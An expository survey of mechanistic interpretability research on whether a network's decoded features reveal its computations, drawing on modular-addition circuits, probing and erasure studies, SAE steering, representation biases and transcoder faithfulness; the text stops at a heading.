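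The output depends on only one direction in this ten-dimensional layer, the one for x², but many other quantities can be decoded from the layer. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is x, and ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is its absolute value. Nothing in the activations distinguishes the direction for x². If x is equally likely to be any whole number from −5 to 5, the direction in which the activations vary most gives ReLU(x) about ten times as much weight as ReLU(x − 4), whereas the output gives ReLU(x) half as much weight as ReLU(x − 4). The direction of greatest variation also gives the two groups of units opposite signs, so it roughly tracks x rather than x².

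In such a small network, we could find the right direction by looking at the output weights. Apollo's researchers therefore describe a larger version, in which 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions. Each function uses a group of ten neurons, so the groups overlap. Each group may have only one direction that matters to later layers, but its other directions may still look meaningful because they are active on inputs related to the same task.

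### Replies to the argument

In the comments, several readers accepted these examples but thought the conclusion too strong. One said the examples "don't justify the title", since a layer's activations contain everything the network needs for its prediction and are therefore a good place to start. Another suggested that researchers could first decompose each layer separately, then merge or adjust the features as they fit them into circuits. Apollo conceded in reply that the post has no conclusive argument against this plan, which is why its title includes "may be".

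Commenters also proposed testing features by intervening on them. If changing a feature has the expected effect on the output, the network presumably uses that feature. Apollo replied that this gives some evidence, but that it would be hard to tell a true feature from one that points in nearly the same direction. A similar problem arises in the example with colors and shapes. Replacing "red square" with "blue square" would turn off the next layer's "red" unit and turn on its "blue" unit, as expected, even though that layer doesn't use combinations of color and shape.

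One commenter doubted that the choice between the two lists matters, arguing that the list of objects does not misrepresent the computation because adding the effects of "red square" and "red circle" on a later unit gives the effect of "red". Apollo replied that the same defense would work for raw neurons. Neurons describe the activations perfectly, and every feature is a weighted sum of neurons, but nobody thinks that a list of neurons explains a network. Apollo said that "the whole job of a decomposition" is to find the right sums by studying later computations.

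Apollo's response is convincing for anyone who wants to know the operations, because the commenter's method of recovering "red" already uses the later weights. The list of objects is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the network represents color. The post suggests using information from several layers or decomposing the weights directly. As another commenter pointed out, using several layers is not enough by itself. A transcoder trained to imitate a layer that only rotates its inputs could still learn patterns in the data that the layer does not use.

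Lawrence Chan, who helped reverse-engineer several small networks, takes a broader view of what counts as a feature. Chan imagines a network that classifies twenty images as blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs or red cubes. We could describe one of its layers with two features (color and shape), four (one for each kind of object) or twenty (one for each image). Chan places these descriptions on a spectrum from memorized cases, through groups of cases, to the true "computational primitives" of the network's algorithm.

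Each description is useful. If the network treats all blue eggs alike, a tester can check four kinds of input instead of every image. Software testers do the same when they divide a program's inputs into classes that the program should treat alike. But Chan accepts that an algorithm built from the wrong features will probably generalize differently from the network. Chan also knows of no features outside toy models trained on algorithmic tasks that are definitely true primitives. The best-studied of these tasks is modular addition.

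### Addition on a circle

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers in this way, with 113 in place of 12. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got those right, but it needed about 10,000 passes through the data to get nearly all the others right.

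The network first converts each number into an embedding, a vector of 128 activations. Nanda and colleagues found that the embeddings consist mainly of sines and cosines at a few frequencies. For a frequency k, the features of a number a are cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is 2πk/113. These are the coordinates of a point on a circle. When k is 1, the numbers from 0 to 112 go around the circle in order, and when k is 14, each number is 14 places further around than the one before. Six frequencies stood out in the embeddings, but later parts of the network made significant use of only five. A list of features taken from the embeddings alone would have included the extra one.

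Adding two numbers on a circle means adding their angles, which two identities from trigonometry make possible:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

On a 12-hour clock with 12 at an angle of zero, 1 o'clock is at 30 degrees and 2 o'clock is at 60. The angle-addition formula for cosine gives 0.87 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.87 = 0, and the one for sine gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. These are the cosine and sine of 90 degrees, which is 3 o'clock.

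The network then gives every possible answer c a score, which is roughly a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies. Each cosine is highest when c is the right answer. The cosine equals cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc), and since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each c, they can be weights. One frequency alone would give some wrong answers nearly the top score, but which wrong answers score highly depends on the frequency.

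The network has attention and a middle layer of 512 ReLU units between the embeddings and the scores. Nanda and colleagues used the weights from that layer to the scores to find the directions that matter, much as Apollo would later recommend. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, account for almost all of those weights. Multiples of cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explain 93% to 98% of the variance in the activations along these directions. Removing everything except the ten directions halved the network's loss. Removing the ten directions instead made the network do worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

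### How the middle layer multiplies

These results established the features at the start and end of the calculation. Between them, the formulas require the network to multiply cosines and sines, but the middle layer can only compute weighted sums and ReLUs. Nanda and colleagues found that most of the layer's units were well approximated by products of sines and cosines at a single frequency. Replacing 433 of the units with these approximations raised the loss by only 3%. They checked the approximations by running the network on all possible inputs, so they knew the layer's outputs but not how its ReLUs produced them.

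Chan later guessed that the layer multiplies by subtracting one square from another:

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

For example, 3 × 2 = (3 + 2)²/4 − (3 − 2)²/4 = 25/4 − 1/4 = 6. A few ReLU units can approximate a square, as in the Apollo example, so the layer could have worked this way. The guess also fitted the layer's known input and output features.

The answer that Chan eventually accepted came from Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, a paper that Chan co-wrote. They studied transformers that add modulo 59 and whose attention always gives a and b equal weight. The middle layer therefore receives the average of two points on a circle:

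cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

Each unit in the layer responds most to its own direction on the circle, given by an angle φ. Yip and colleagues found that the weights from a unit to the possible answers also follow a cosine wave, and that the angle of this wave is almost exactly 2φ. Apart from a factor that depends on a − b, the unit therefore adds this to the score for c:

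ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ)

If there were a unit for every angle around the circle, the sum would become an integral equal to ⅔·cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the score the network needs. A real layer has a limited number of units, so it approximates the integral as a row of thin rectangles approximates the area under a curve. For example, when a + b and c are both 0, the integral is 0.67, while 12 evenly spaced units would give 0.72 and 24 would give 0.68.

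On this account, the product appears only in the sum over all the units with the same frequency, and no unit or small group of units multiplies anything. In the main network that Yip and colleagues studied, the sum was within 3% to 5% of the integral on average. They also used the weights to prove that the relative error on any input could not exceed 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. These limits are loose, but proving them did not require running the network on every input. The integral also worked well for most of the frequencies in 100 of the 151 networks they trained. It may not apply to the original network, which had learned attention.

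He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found the same doubled angles in networks with no attention at all. They describe the sum of the units' contributions as a majority vote, in which each contribution is noisy but the noise cancels because the angles are evenly spread. Their theory replaces the ReLU with squaring, which makes the doubled angle easy to explain. Squaring cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) produces several terms, one of which is cos(w(a + b) + 2φ). Two of the others do not cancel in the sum, and they favor the wrong answers 2a and 2b half as strongly as the right one. The right answer still scores highest, but because of these two terms the paper calls the result a "flawed" indicator of it.

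The vote and the integral are compatible, since both describe a sum over evenly spread angles. Squaring is one way to obtain the products, so Chan's guess was close for networks whose units square their inputs. For the ReLU networks, however, researchers needed the pattern of angles in the weights to explain how the layer works.

### Clocks and pizzas

The features in the embedding are also compatible with different ways of combining a and b. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two algorithms that both start with points on a circle. The clock algorithm adds the angles, as in the formulas above, which requires multiplication. The pizza algorithm averages the two points, which usually gives a point inside the circle, and then determines which slice of the pizza that point falls in. This requires only absolute values, which ReLUs can easily compute.

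A 12-hour clock shows how the pizza algorithm works. The pairs 3 + 3, 2 + 4 and 1 + 5 all make 6, and the average of each pair lies on the line from the center to 3 o'clock. The pair 7 + 11 makes 18, which is also 6 on the clock, and its average lies on the line from the center to 9 o'clock. Each answer therefore corresponds to a pair of opposite slices. The method fails for 0 + 6 because the two points are opposite each other, so their average is the center, which belongs to every slice. A network can compensate by using several frequencies, since two numbers that are nearly opposite at one frequency are usually not opposite at the others.

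Researchers can tell the pizza and clock algorithms apart by their scores. The pizza algorithm multiplies the score for c by the absolute value of cos(w(a − b)/2), which is close to zero when the points for a and b are nearly opposite. The clock algorithm's scores do not depend on a − b. Zhong and colleagues concluded that learned attention tends to lead to the clock algorithm and uniform attention to the pizza algorithm.

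The scores were misleading. In Yip and colleagues' main network, which has uniform attention and should therefore use the pizza algorithm, the clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the scores and the pizza formula only 86%. They resolved this by splitting each ReLU(x) into half of x plus half of its absolute value. In the scores that came from the absolute value, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the clock formula 85%. The units also respond weakly to a second frequency, usually twice their main one, which raises the right answer's score just when a and b are nearly opposite. The network thus uses the pizza algorithm with a correction that makes its scores look like the clock's.

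Two papers from 2025 argue that the clock and the pizza are not really different. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) treat both as versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem says, for example, that we can identify a whole number from 0 to 90 from its remainders after division by 7 and 13. If these are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. In the approximate version, each unit is active only when the answer is in a certain group of numbers, and combining units with different frequencies leaves one answer. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

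McCracken and colleagues compare the clock and the pizza to two programs that carry out the same search with different data structures. This comparison supports calling them one algorithm at a coarse level of description, but their steps can still differ. Repeated addition is likewise one algorithm in decimal and in Roman numerals, although the steps for manipulating the written symbols differ.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the clock does not arise in practice. They trained hundreds of networks and looked at the numbers that enter the middle layer's ReLUs. If attention had already added the angles, these numbers would trace a circle. In networks with learned attention, including one that Zhong and colleagues released as an example of the clock, the numbers instead filled a disc, as averages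 of two points on a circle do. Two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variance. Networks with uniform attention gave nearly the same result. The exception was a design without attention that receives the two embeddings side by side. Its activations formed a torus (the surface of a ring).

This is good evidence against the version of the clock in which attention does the multiplying. It is consistent with Nanda and colleagues' finding that the cosine and sine of w(a + b) are present after the ReLUs, because the disc describes the inputs to the ReLUs.

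### Choosing features to suit the operation

Work on modular multiplication shows that researchers may need to know the operation before they can find the right features. Networks learn to multiply modulo a prime about as readily as they learn to add, but earlier analyses found that the multiplication networks used all the frequencies instead of a few, which suggested a different and less interpretable algorithm. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the apparent complexity came from describing the network with sines and cosines suited to addition.

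*The Discrete-Log Clock* instead uses features suited to multiplication, which depend on discrete logarithms. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so every number from 1 to 6 has a logarithm between 0 and 5. To multiply 2 by 6, we add their logarithms, 2 and 3, and look up the number whose logarithm is 5. This gives 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. When the paper arranges the numbers by their logarithms, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to multiply by adding on a circle. The algorithm is readable only under this description, although the weights and activations are the same under both.

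### How far the features narrowed the search

Knowing the features ruled out many possible operations. Once researchers had found points on circles in the embedding, they no longer needed to consider a stored table of answers or column addition with carrying, and every later account has used the same sines and cosines. What remained open needed other evidence:

| Question | Evidence that helped to answer it |
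|---|---|
| Which features does the middle layer pass on? | The weights to the scores, and the effect of removing directions |
| How do ReLUs produce the products? | The doubled angles in the weights |
| Why do pizza networks have scores like the clock's? | Splitting the ReLU into two parts, and the units' second frequency |
| Does attention add the angles or average the points? | The numbers that enter the ReLUs |
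| Is modular multiplication a different kind of algorithm? | Features based on discrete logarithms |

Researchers could answer the question about attention almost entirely from activations, because the rival operations would have produced different variables, a circle or a disc. They could not answer the question about products in the same way, because multiplying, subtracting squares and approximating an integral can all turn the same inputs into nearly the same outputs. Nanda and colleagues published the features in January 2023, but the integral explanation did not appear until December 2024, even though the layer has only 512 units and performs a single task.

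## Can a variable go unused, or a computation leave no variable?

The embeddings of Nanda and colleagues' network contained a variable, the sixth frequency, that later layers hardly used. A network may also compute something but leave little trace of it in its activations. A list of variables could therefore mislead someone who wants to know the operations, by including variables that do nothing or omitting some that matter.

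### Information a network does not need

The usual test for decodability is probing, in which researchers train a simple model, called a probe, to predict a variable from a layer's activations. To look for tense, for example, they run a trained network on sentences whose tense they know, train the probe on the resulting activations, and test it on new sentences. If the probe does much better than always guessing the more common tense, they conclude that the layer encodes tense.

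*Pareto Probing* (2020) gives the usual reason for keeping probes simple, which is that a complex probe may learn the task itself. For example, a probe with a hidden layer could predict exclusive-or perfectly from the raw inputs a and b by computing it. A linear probe could not, so its success on a later layer would be better evidence that the network had computed exclusive-or.

Even then, the network may not use what the probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one set of training data, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then probed the networks with sentences in both tenses. A probe recovered the tense from one network trained on the past-tense data with 82.8% accuracy, compared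 with 82.9% for a network trained on an equally large sample of mixed tenses. Guessing would have given 50%. The results were similar for whether the subject or object was singular or plural.

Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on a different task. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, again with little difference between the two kinds of training data. A network can therefore retain a variable from earlier training, and it can also learn one by accident.

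They demonstrated the accidental kind with strings of letters. The network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b, and they inserted a c later in half of the strings at random. A probe could detect the c well above chance, although the c was irrelevant to the answer. Networks with fewer hidden units did the task equally well but retained less information about the c, which suggests that spare capacity partly explains why the information was retained.

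### Erasing what the probe finds

A more direct test is to remove a property from the activations and see whether the network gets worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) with BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it used, and repeated this on what remained until no probe did noticeably better than guessing. They then passed the altered vectors to BERT's output layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

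The table gives the results when BERT could see the word it had to predict. Its accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

| Property | Accuracy of the probe | BERT's accuracy after erasing the property | BERT's accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
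| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Erasing the broad part of speech (noun, verb and so on) did far more damage than random removal. Erasing phrase boundaries did no damage, although a probe could find them easily. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret, because erasing them meant removing 738 of the vector's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did almost as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the damage from erasure, but with only six properties, only a very strong correlation would have been detectable.

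Phrase boundaries look slightly more useful when BERT predicts a hidden word, the task it was trained on. Its accuracy on this task was 57.7%. Erasing the starts of phrases lowered it to 56.9% and erasing the ends to 56.2%, while the random controls stayed above 57%. A variable can therefore be useless for one task and useful for another, even in the same network. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries before the final vectors reach the output layer.

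Erasure can also make an unused variable look important. In the small exclusive-or network, a linear probe can detect inclusive-or from h1 alone, since h1 is above zero whenever either input is 1. But h1 also holds the count of active inputs, so removing it erases both variables. The outputs change from 0, 1, 1 and 0 to 0, 0, 0 and −2, but this doesn't show that the network uses inclusive-or. Elazar and colleagues tried to check for such side effects by supplying the erased property again and retraining the output layer. This restored BERT's accuracy for most properties, but for grammatical relations accuracy reached only 73.8%, so the erasure had probably removed other information too.

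*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* draws a general rule from these findings, which is to distinguish the information someone can decode from the information later computations use. Neuroscientists face the same problem. In studies the paper cites, researchers could decode an object's category from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorized it. The paper recommends changing the information selectively and checking whether later states change as expected. Even if they don't, the network may still use the information, because later parts of a network can partly compensate for a missing one.

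### What activates a feature and what the feature does

Researchers usually label a sparse autoencoder's features by the text that activates them most. Some then steer a language model toward a topic by raising a feature's value while the model generates text. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, showed that these labels poorly predict how steering changes the text.

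Each feature received two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that the feature's direction would favor most if it went straight to the model's output layer. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among these 20. The output score measures how much raising the feature increases the probability of a token on the list after the neutral opening "In my experience,".

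One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Raising the feature's activation moderately after "She saw a" produced a sentence about a teacher, and raising it further made the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Raising its activation by the right amount produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

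The "primary" feature is a variable that the model uses. Arad and colleagues point out that the model wrote as if the previous word had been "primary", and "school" is a likely next word. The label correctly describes what the feature represents, but the feature's effect also depends on what later layers do with it. Someone who knew only the label would probably have expected the model to write "primary". Similarly, a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

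Arad and colleagues gave input and output scores to 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models, and few features scored high on both. High input scores were common in the first half of the layers, and high output scores were common in the last third. Features in between tended to score low on both, perhaps because they take part in intermediate steps that are hard to describe in terms of either input or output tokens.

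Choosing features by their effects also improved steering. On a benchmark that rates how well the text includes the topic, reads fluently and follows instructions, features with output scores of at least 0.1 averaged 0.546 in one layer and 0.470 in another. Sparse autoencoders scored 0.191 and 0.140 in the benchmark's original results, and Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as twofold to threefold. However, their own test without selection scored 0.293 and 0.387, so selection itself improved the results by factors of only about 1.9 and 1.2. Asking for the topic in the prompt scored over 1.07 in the benchmark's original results.

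Later work also found that activations are not enough for choosing features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that, across several tasks and methods, the features whose activations correlated best with a behavior were not the best set for steering toward it. A reader commenting on *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* similarly distinguishes features found by their local statistics from features found by their effect on the whole computation.

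### One easy answer and one hard one

A network can also rely on a variable that occupies only a small part of its activations. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a four-layer network to give two yes-or-no answers about 32 binary inputs. The easy answer was the value of one input, and the hard answer depended on whether the sum of four others was odd or even. The rest were irrelevant.

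The network learned to give both answers perfectly on new inputs. The output layer could read each answer from the last hidden layer with a weighted sum, so by that point both needed the same kind of processing. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy answer alone predicted over 50% of the variance in this hidden layer's activations, while the hard answer alone predicted only about 5%.

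A hidden layer with two units shows how this is possible. Suppose one unit is 3 or −3, depending on the easy answer, and the other is 1 or −1, depending on the hard one. If each answer is equally often yes and no, the variances are 9 and 1, so the easy answer explains 90% of the total variance. The output layer can make up for this difference by multiplying the first unit by 1 and the second by 3, which gives 3 or −3 for both answers.

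Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that the network used both signals. For each, they calculated the average difference in activations between inputs whose answer was yes and those whose answer was no, then added or subtracted a multiple of this difference. They could reverse every easy answer without affecting the hard ones. They could also reverse every hard answer without affecting the easy ones, unless they made the change extremely large. Reversing the hard answers took a smaller change, as expected given their smaller share of the variance.

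### Why the hard answer leaves a fainter trace

One cause is the order of learning. The network learned the easy answer almost immediately, and that answer's share of the variance kept growing while the network learned the hard one. Teaching a network the hard answer first narrowed the gap, but the easy answer still accounted for more of the variance.

Another cause is that a network can compute a hard answer in more ways. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of exclusive-or and describe two methods for computing it. The two small exclusive-or networks use these methods, and their hidden layers do not determine each other. A large network can mix several such methods, which spreads its computation of the hard answer over many directions. Measuring only how activations vary with the final answer then misses much of that computation.

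To include intermediate steps, the researchers measured how much variance all 16 combinations of the four relevant inputs explained together, which can capture any step that depends only on those inputs. A large gap remained in networks that learned both answers at once. The gap disappeared in networks that learned the hard answer first, and the hard answer's inputs sometimes explained slightly more variance. Neither cause alone accounted for the gap.

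Answers that were yes in only 10% of the data explained less variance than equally difficult ones that were yes in half of it. In transformers that gave several answers in a row, earlier answers usually explained more variance near the output. But hard answers explained slightly more variance than easy ones when the researchers combined one common training method with switching off random units during training. Some image classifiers also represented an object's shape more strongly than its color, although they learned color first.

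### Misleading comparisons and the word "bias"

Many methods, including principal component analysis, treat variance as a measure of importance. When Lampinen and colleagues used principal component analysis to keep only the top two directions in one of their networks, the network still got every easy answer right but did no better than chance on the hard ones. It needed at least four directions to do better. They expect sparse autoencoders to have a similar weakness, because these are trained to reproduce the largest variations in a layer, but they did not test this.

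Comparing networks by their similarity matrices was misleading too. A network trained on both answers looked very similar to one trained only on the easy answer and very different from one trained only on the hard answer. Some networks trained on the same hard tasks looked less similar to each other than to networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs. Braun and colleagues chose a linear network's weights to show that such mismatches are possible, but here the mismatches arose in ordinary training.

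In their 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues sympathize with the objection to calling a network biased because it represents an easy answer more strongly. The objection is that this pattern reflects real differences between the tasks and has real consequences. For example, when they trained new classifiers on a network's activations, and both answers predicted a new label equally well, the classifiers tended to rely on the easy one. They reply that the pattern biases researchers' conclusions, whether or not we call the network itself biased.

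This answer is reasonable, and it means the mistake is to infer a variable's importance from its variance. The network in their main experiment gives both answers perfectly, so it has no fault to correct. Calling its representations biased assumes that two variables with equal roles should vary equally, but the output layer works just as well when they don't. The 2024 paper also accepts that one could count a task's complexity as part of its computational role, in which case the two roles were not equal.

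Interventions help only once researchers know what to change. Lampinen and colleagues note that researchers usually choose these targets using the same methods that favor large variations, so they may confirm the role of the easy variable and never look for the hard one. The paper recommends describing the system's behavior as completely as possible. In its experiment, such a description would show that the strongest signal could not explain half of the network's answers.

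### Computing with encrypted numbers

The most extreme example Lampinen and colleagues give of a gap between representation and computation is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Decrypting the result of any step would give the result of the same step on the original data.

We can illustrate this with a simplified version of a scheme that Marten van Dijk, Craig Gentry and colleagues published in 2010. We choose a secret odd number, such as 101. To encrypt a bit (a 0 or a 1), we add it to a multiple of 101 and a small even number. For example, we could encrypt a 1 as 7 × 101 + 6 + 1 = 714 and another 1 as 4 × 101 + 4 + 1 = 409. To decrypt a number, we divide it by 101 and look at the remainder. The bit is 1 if the remainder is odd and 0 if it is even.

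| | First input | Second input | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number the computer holds | 714 | 409 | 1,123 | 292,026 |
| Remainder after division by 101 | 7 | 5 | 12 | 35 |
| Hidden bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Adding the encrypted numbers computes exclusive-or on the hidden bits, and multiplying them computes "and". Anyone watching the computer would see ordinary arithmetic on large numbers, but without the secret number they would not know what it does to the hidden bits. The numbers do not reveal the bits in any obvious way, since 714 is even and 409 is odd but both stand for 1.

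The example proves that a system can compute reliably with variables that no simple probe would find, but not that neural networks learn to do this. Lampinen and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that such inefficiency may push learned systems toward simpler representations. In this scheme, for example, the remainders grow with each multiplication, and decryption fails once they get too large, so long calculations need extra steps to reduce them.

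There are other reasons to doubt that training would produce anything similar. Changing 714 to 715 flips the hidden bit, so a small error in an activation could reverse its meaning. Training improves a network through many small changes to its weights, which works poorly when small changes have erratic effects. An ordinary network also has to turn its activations into a readable answer, and ReLU units are badly suited to finding remainders. Ordinary training also doesn't reward the network for hiding its variables. This makes encryption unlikely, but it doesn't rule out milder codes that a linear probe would miss.

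### Tacit representation

The encrypted bits are hard to read, but each is still stored in a particular number, whereas some knowledge may have no such location. In his 1983 essay *Styles of Mental Representation*, Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit, implicit and tacit representation. A system represents something explicitly if some part of the system stands for it and the system can read that part. It represents something implicitly if that thing follows logically from what the system represents explicitly. For example, a database that lists Ann as older than Bob and Bob as older than Carl implicitly represents Ann as older than Carl. A system represents something tacitly if it shows that knowledge in what it does, but no part of it stands for that knowledge.

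Dennett had given an example in a 1977 review of a book by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A programmer criticized a rival's chess program by saying that it thought it should get its queen out early. The remark helped predict how the program would play, but the program contained no statement of that aim. The tendency came from many other rules working together.

Spitzer's *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (2016) applies the idea to female crickets, which find males of their own species by their song. The female's breathing tube transmits sound best at the frequency of that song, and each burst of song makes her turn and move toward it, so she doesn't need separate steps for recognizing the song, locating it and planning a route. The philosopher Andy Clark concluded that she does this without anything worth calling an internal representation. Spitzer replies that any system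 that gets and uses information about its surroundings must represent it in some way, and recommends classing such cases as tacit representation. The disagreement is partly about words, since neither account requires a part of the cricket that stands for "the song of my species".

The rule that the exclusive-or network follows is tacit in the same sense. Its activations give the count, the AND and the answer for one pair of inputs, but none of them stands for the rule "output 1 when exactly one input is 1", which covers all four pairs. The network follows that rule because of its weights and ReLUs. It still needs some intermediate values to compute exclusive-or, so it does not support the view that weights are the more basic part of any network and readable features are only by-products of some computations. But those values need not match the steps in our description. On Yip and colleagues'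 account of modular addition, no single unit holds the product of two cosines, although the standard formula includes several such products.

### Rules in the wiring

Cognitive scientists had a version of this debate in the 1980s. Connectionists modeled the mind with neural networks, while their opponents thought the mind works like a classical computer, by manipulating symbols. In a 1986 book chapter, the connectionists James McClelland, David Rumelhart and Geoffrey Hinton argued that a network's knowledge is in its connections. The network stores connection strengths that let it recreate the patterns it has learned, rather than copies of those patterns to look up when needed, so using the knowledge is part of processing the input.

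Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, accepted that the weights are a network's "only form of memory", but denied that a lack of explicit rules distinguishes networks from classical machines. A classical machine can have its rules built into its wiring, like the special-purpose machines that Burks and colleagues described, and so follow its program without containing a statement of it. But it must explicitly represent its data, the symbols it reads and writes.

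Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the real disagreement was about the form of these data. In a classical system, the representation of "John loves Mary" has parts for John, loving and Mary, which the system can rearrange to represent "Mary loves John". They argued that people's thoughts have this structure and that connectionist models lack it. Chater and Oaksford replied in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (1990) by pointing to many attempts to build structured representations in networks. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) placed the difference in processing instead, arguing that behavior comes from satisfying "soft constraints" rather than interpreting hard rules.

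The argument about wiring supports a distinction between variables and operations, whichever side was right about the mind. A machine can perform an operation without representing it, but it cannot represent a variable without some state that carries the variable's value. In a layered network, the activations are those states, and the weights can implement an operation without any activation representing it.

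### What a catalogue of features leaves out

None of this refutes the claim that every computed feature in a layered network is the output of a computation on earlier features. The unneeded tense in Ravichander and colleagues' networks is computed from earlier features, and so is the faint signal for the hard answer. Even a network that used homomorphic encryption would compute each encrypted number from earlier ones. Conversely, every computation in a layered network leaves some number behind, because each unit that does arithmetic produces an activation, although it may be one that nobody can interpret.

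Tacit knowledge limits what someone can learn from a catalogue that lists only features and what activates them. A catalogue of the exclusive-or network's hidden layer would list the count and the AND. The same entries would be correct for the version that computes inclusive-or, because the two networks differ only in an output weight.

The one-object view can avoid this problem by including the formula for every feature, since the formulas contain the weights. The list then determines everything the network does, including its tacit knowledge, but it may not state that knowledge in a form that people can recognize. For example, the code of Dennett's chess program determined every move the program made. Anyone who played a few games against it could have noticed that it tended to bring its queen out early, but a search of the code would have found no rule about doing so.

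## Can the operations be found without first finding the variables?

Some methods look for a network's operations without starting from a list of features. They treat the operations as the units of analysis, and either imitate what each layer does or split the weights into parts. If these methods needed no knowledge of the variables, operations could be found without first finding the variables.

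### Imitating a layer

A sparse autoencoder only reproduces a layer's activations, whereas a transcoder predicts the layer's output from its input, and so must approximate the layer's computation. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector e, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder vector d, which the feature adds to the output. The effective weight from feature 1 to feature 2 in a later layer is d₁·e₂. This weight is fixed after training, so only the value of feature 1 depends on the input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes this as splitting circuits into input-dependent and input-invariant terms. It found that transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders in sparsity, accuracy and interpretability on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

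Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, thinks researchers underestimated how large this change was. A list of features that accurately describes a layer's activations may be inconvenient for studying the computation, but it is still correct about what the activations contain. A transcoder can give a false account of the computation, because it can produce the right outputs by a different method from the layer's own, just as two sorting programs can return the same list by different steps.

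Olah's example is a layer that computes the absolute value of each input as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on random inputs learned these same ReLUs. Olah then made 5% of the data a single repeated input, with 1s in the first three places and 0s elsewhere. The transcoder developed an extra feature that detected this input and produced the whole answer, and its ordinary features for those three places stopped responding to it. The penalty on active features favors this solution because it activates one feature instead of three. But the layer itself processes that input the same way as any other.

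Such a feature can produce wrong outputs on new inputs. Suppose it computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and adds the result to all three outputs. This correctly gives 1, 1 and 1 for the repeated input. If x₃ falls to 0.5, the layer's outputs are 1, 1 and 0.5, but the feature alone gives 0.5 for all three.

As a remedy, Olah suggests comparing how each output changes when each input changes slightly, which does not depend on how the units are ordered or scaled. In the layer, each output responds only to its own input, but the memorized feature makes three outputs respond together. Penalizing this difference removed the memorized feature, although some others remained slightly distorted. Olah does not expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, where superposition gives neurons many small side effects.

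An ordinary transcoder replaces one layer at a time and has to match the true residual stream after each, which limits how far its computation can diverge from the network's. Cross-layer transcoders are less constrained because their features can write to several later layers. Suppose a network's first layer computes whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and its second layer checks whether both are true. Both are true for only four of the sixteen possible inputs, so a cross-layer transcoder could detect each of those four in the first layer and write the answer straight to the second layer's output, skipping the intermediate step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this kind of shortcut in a Boolean network whose true circuit was known.

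### Splitting the weights

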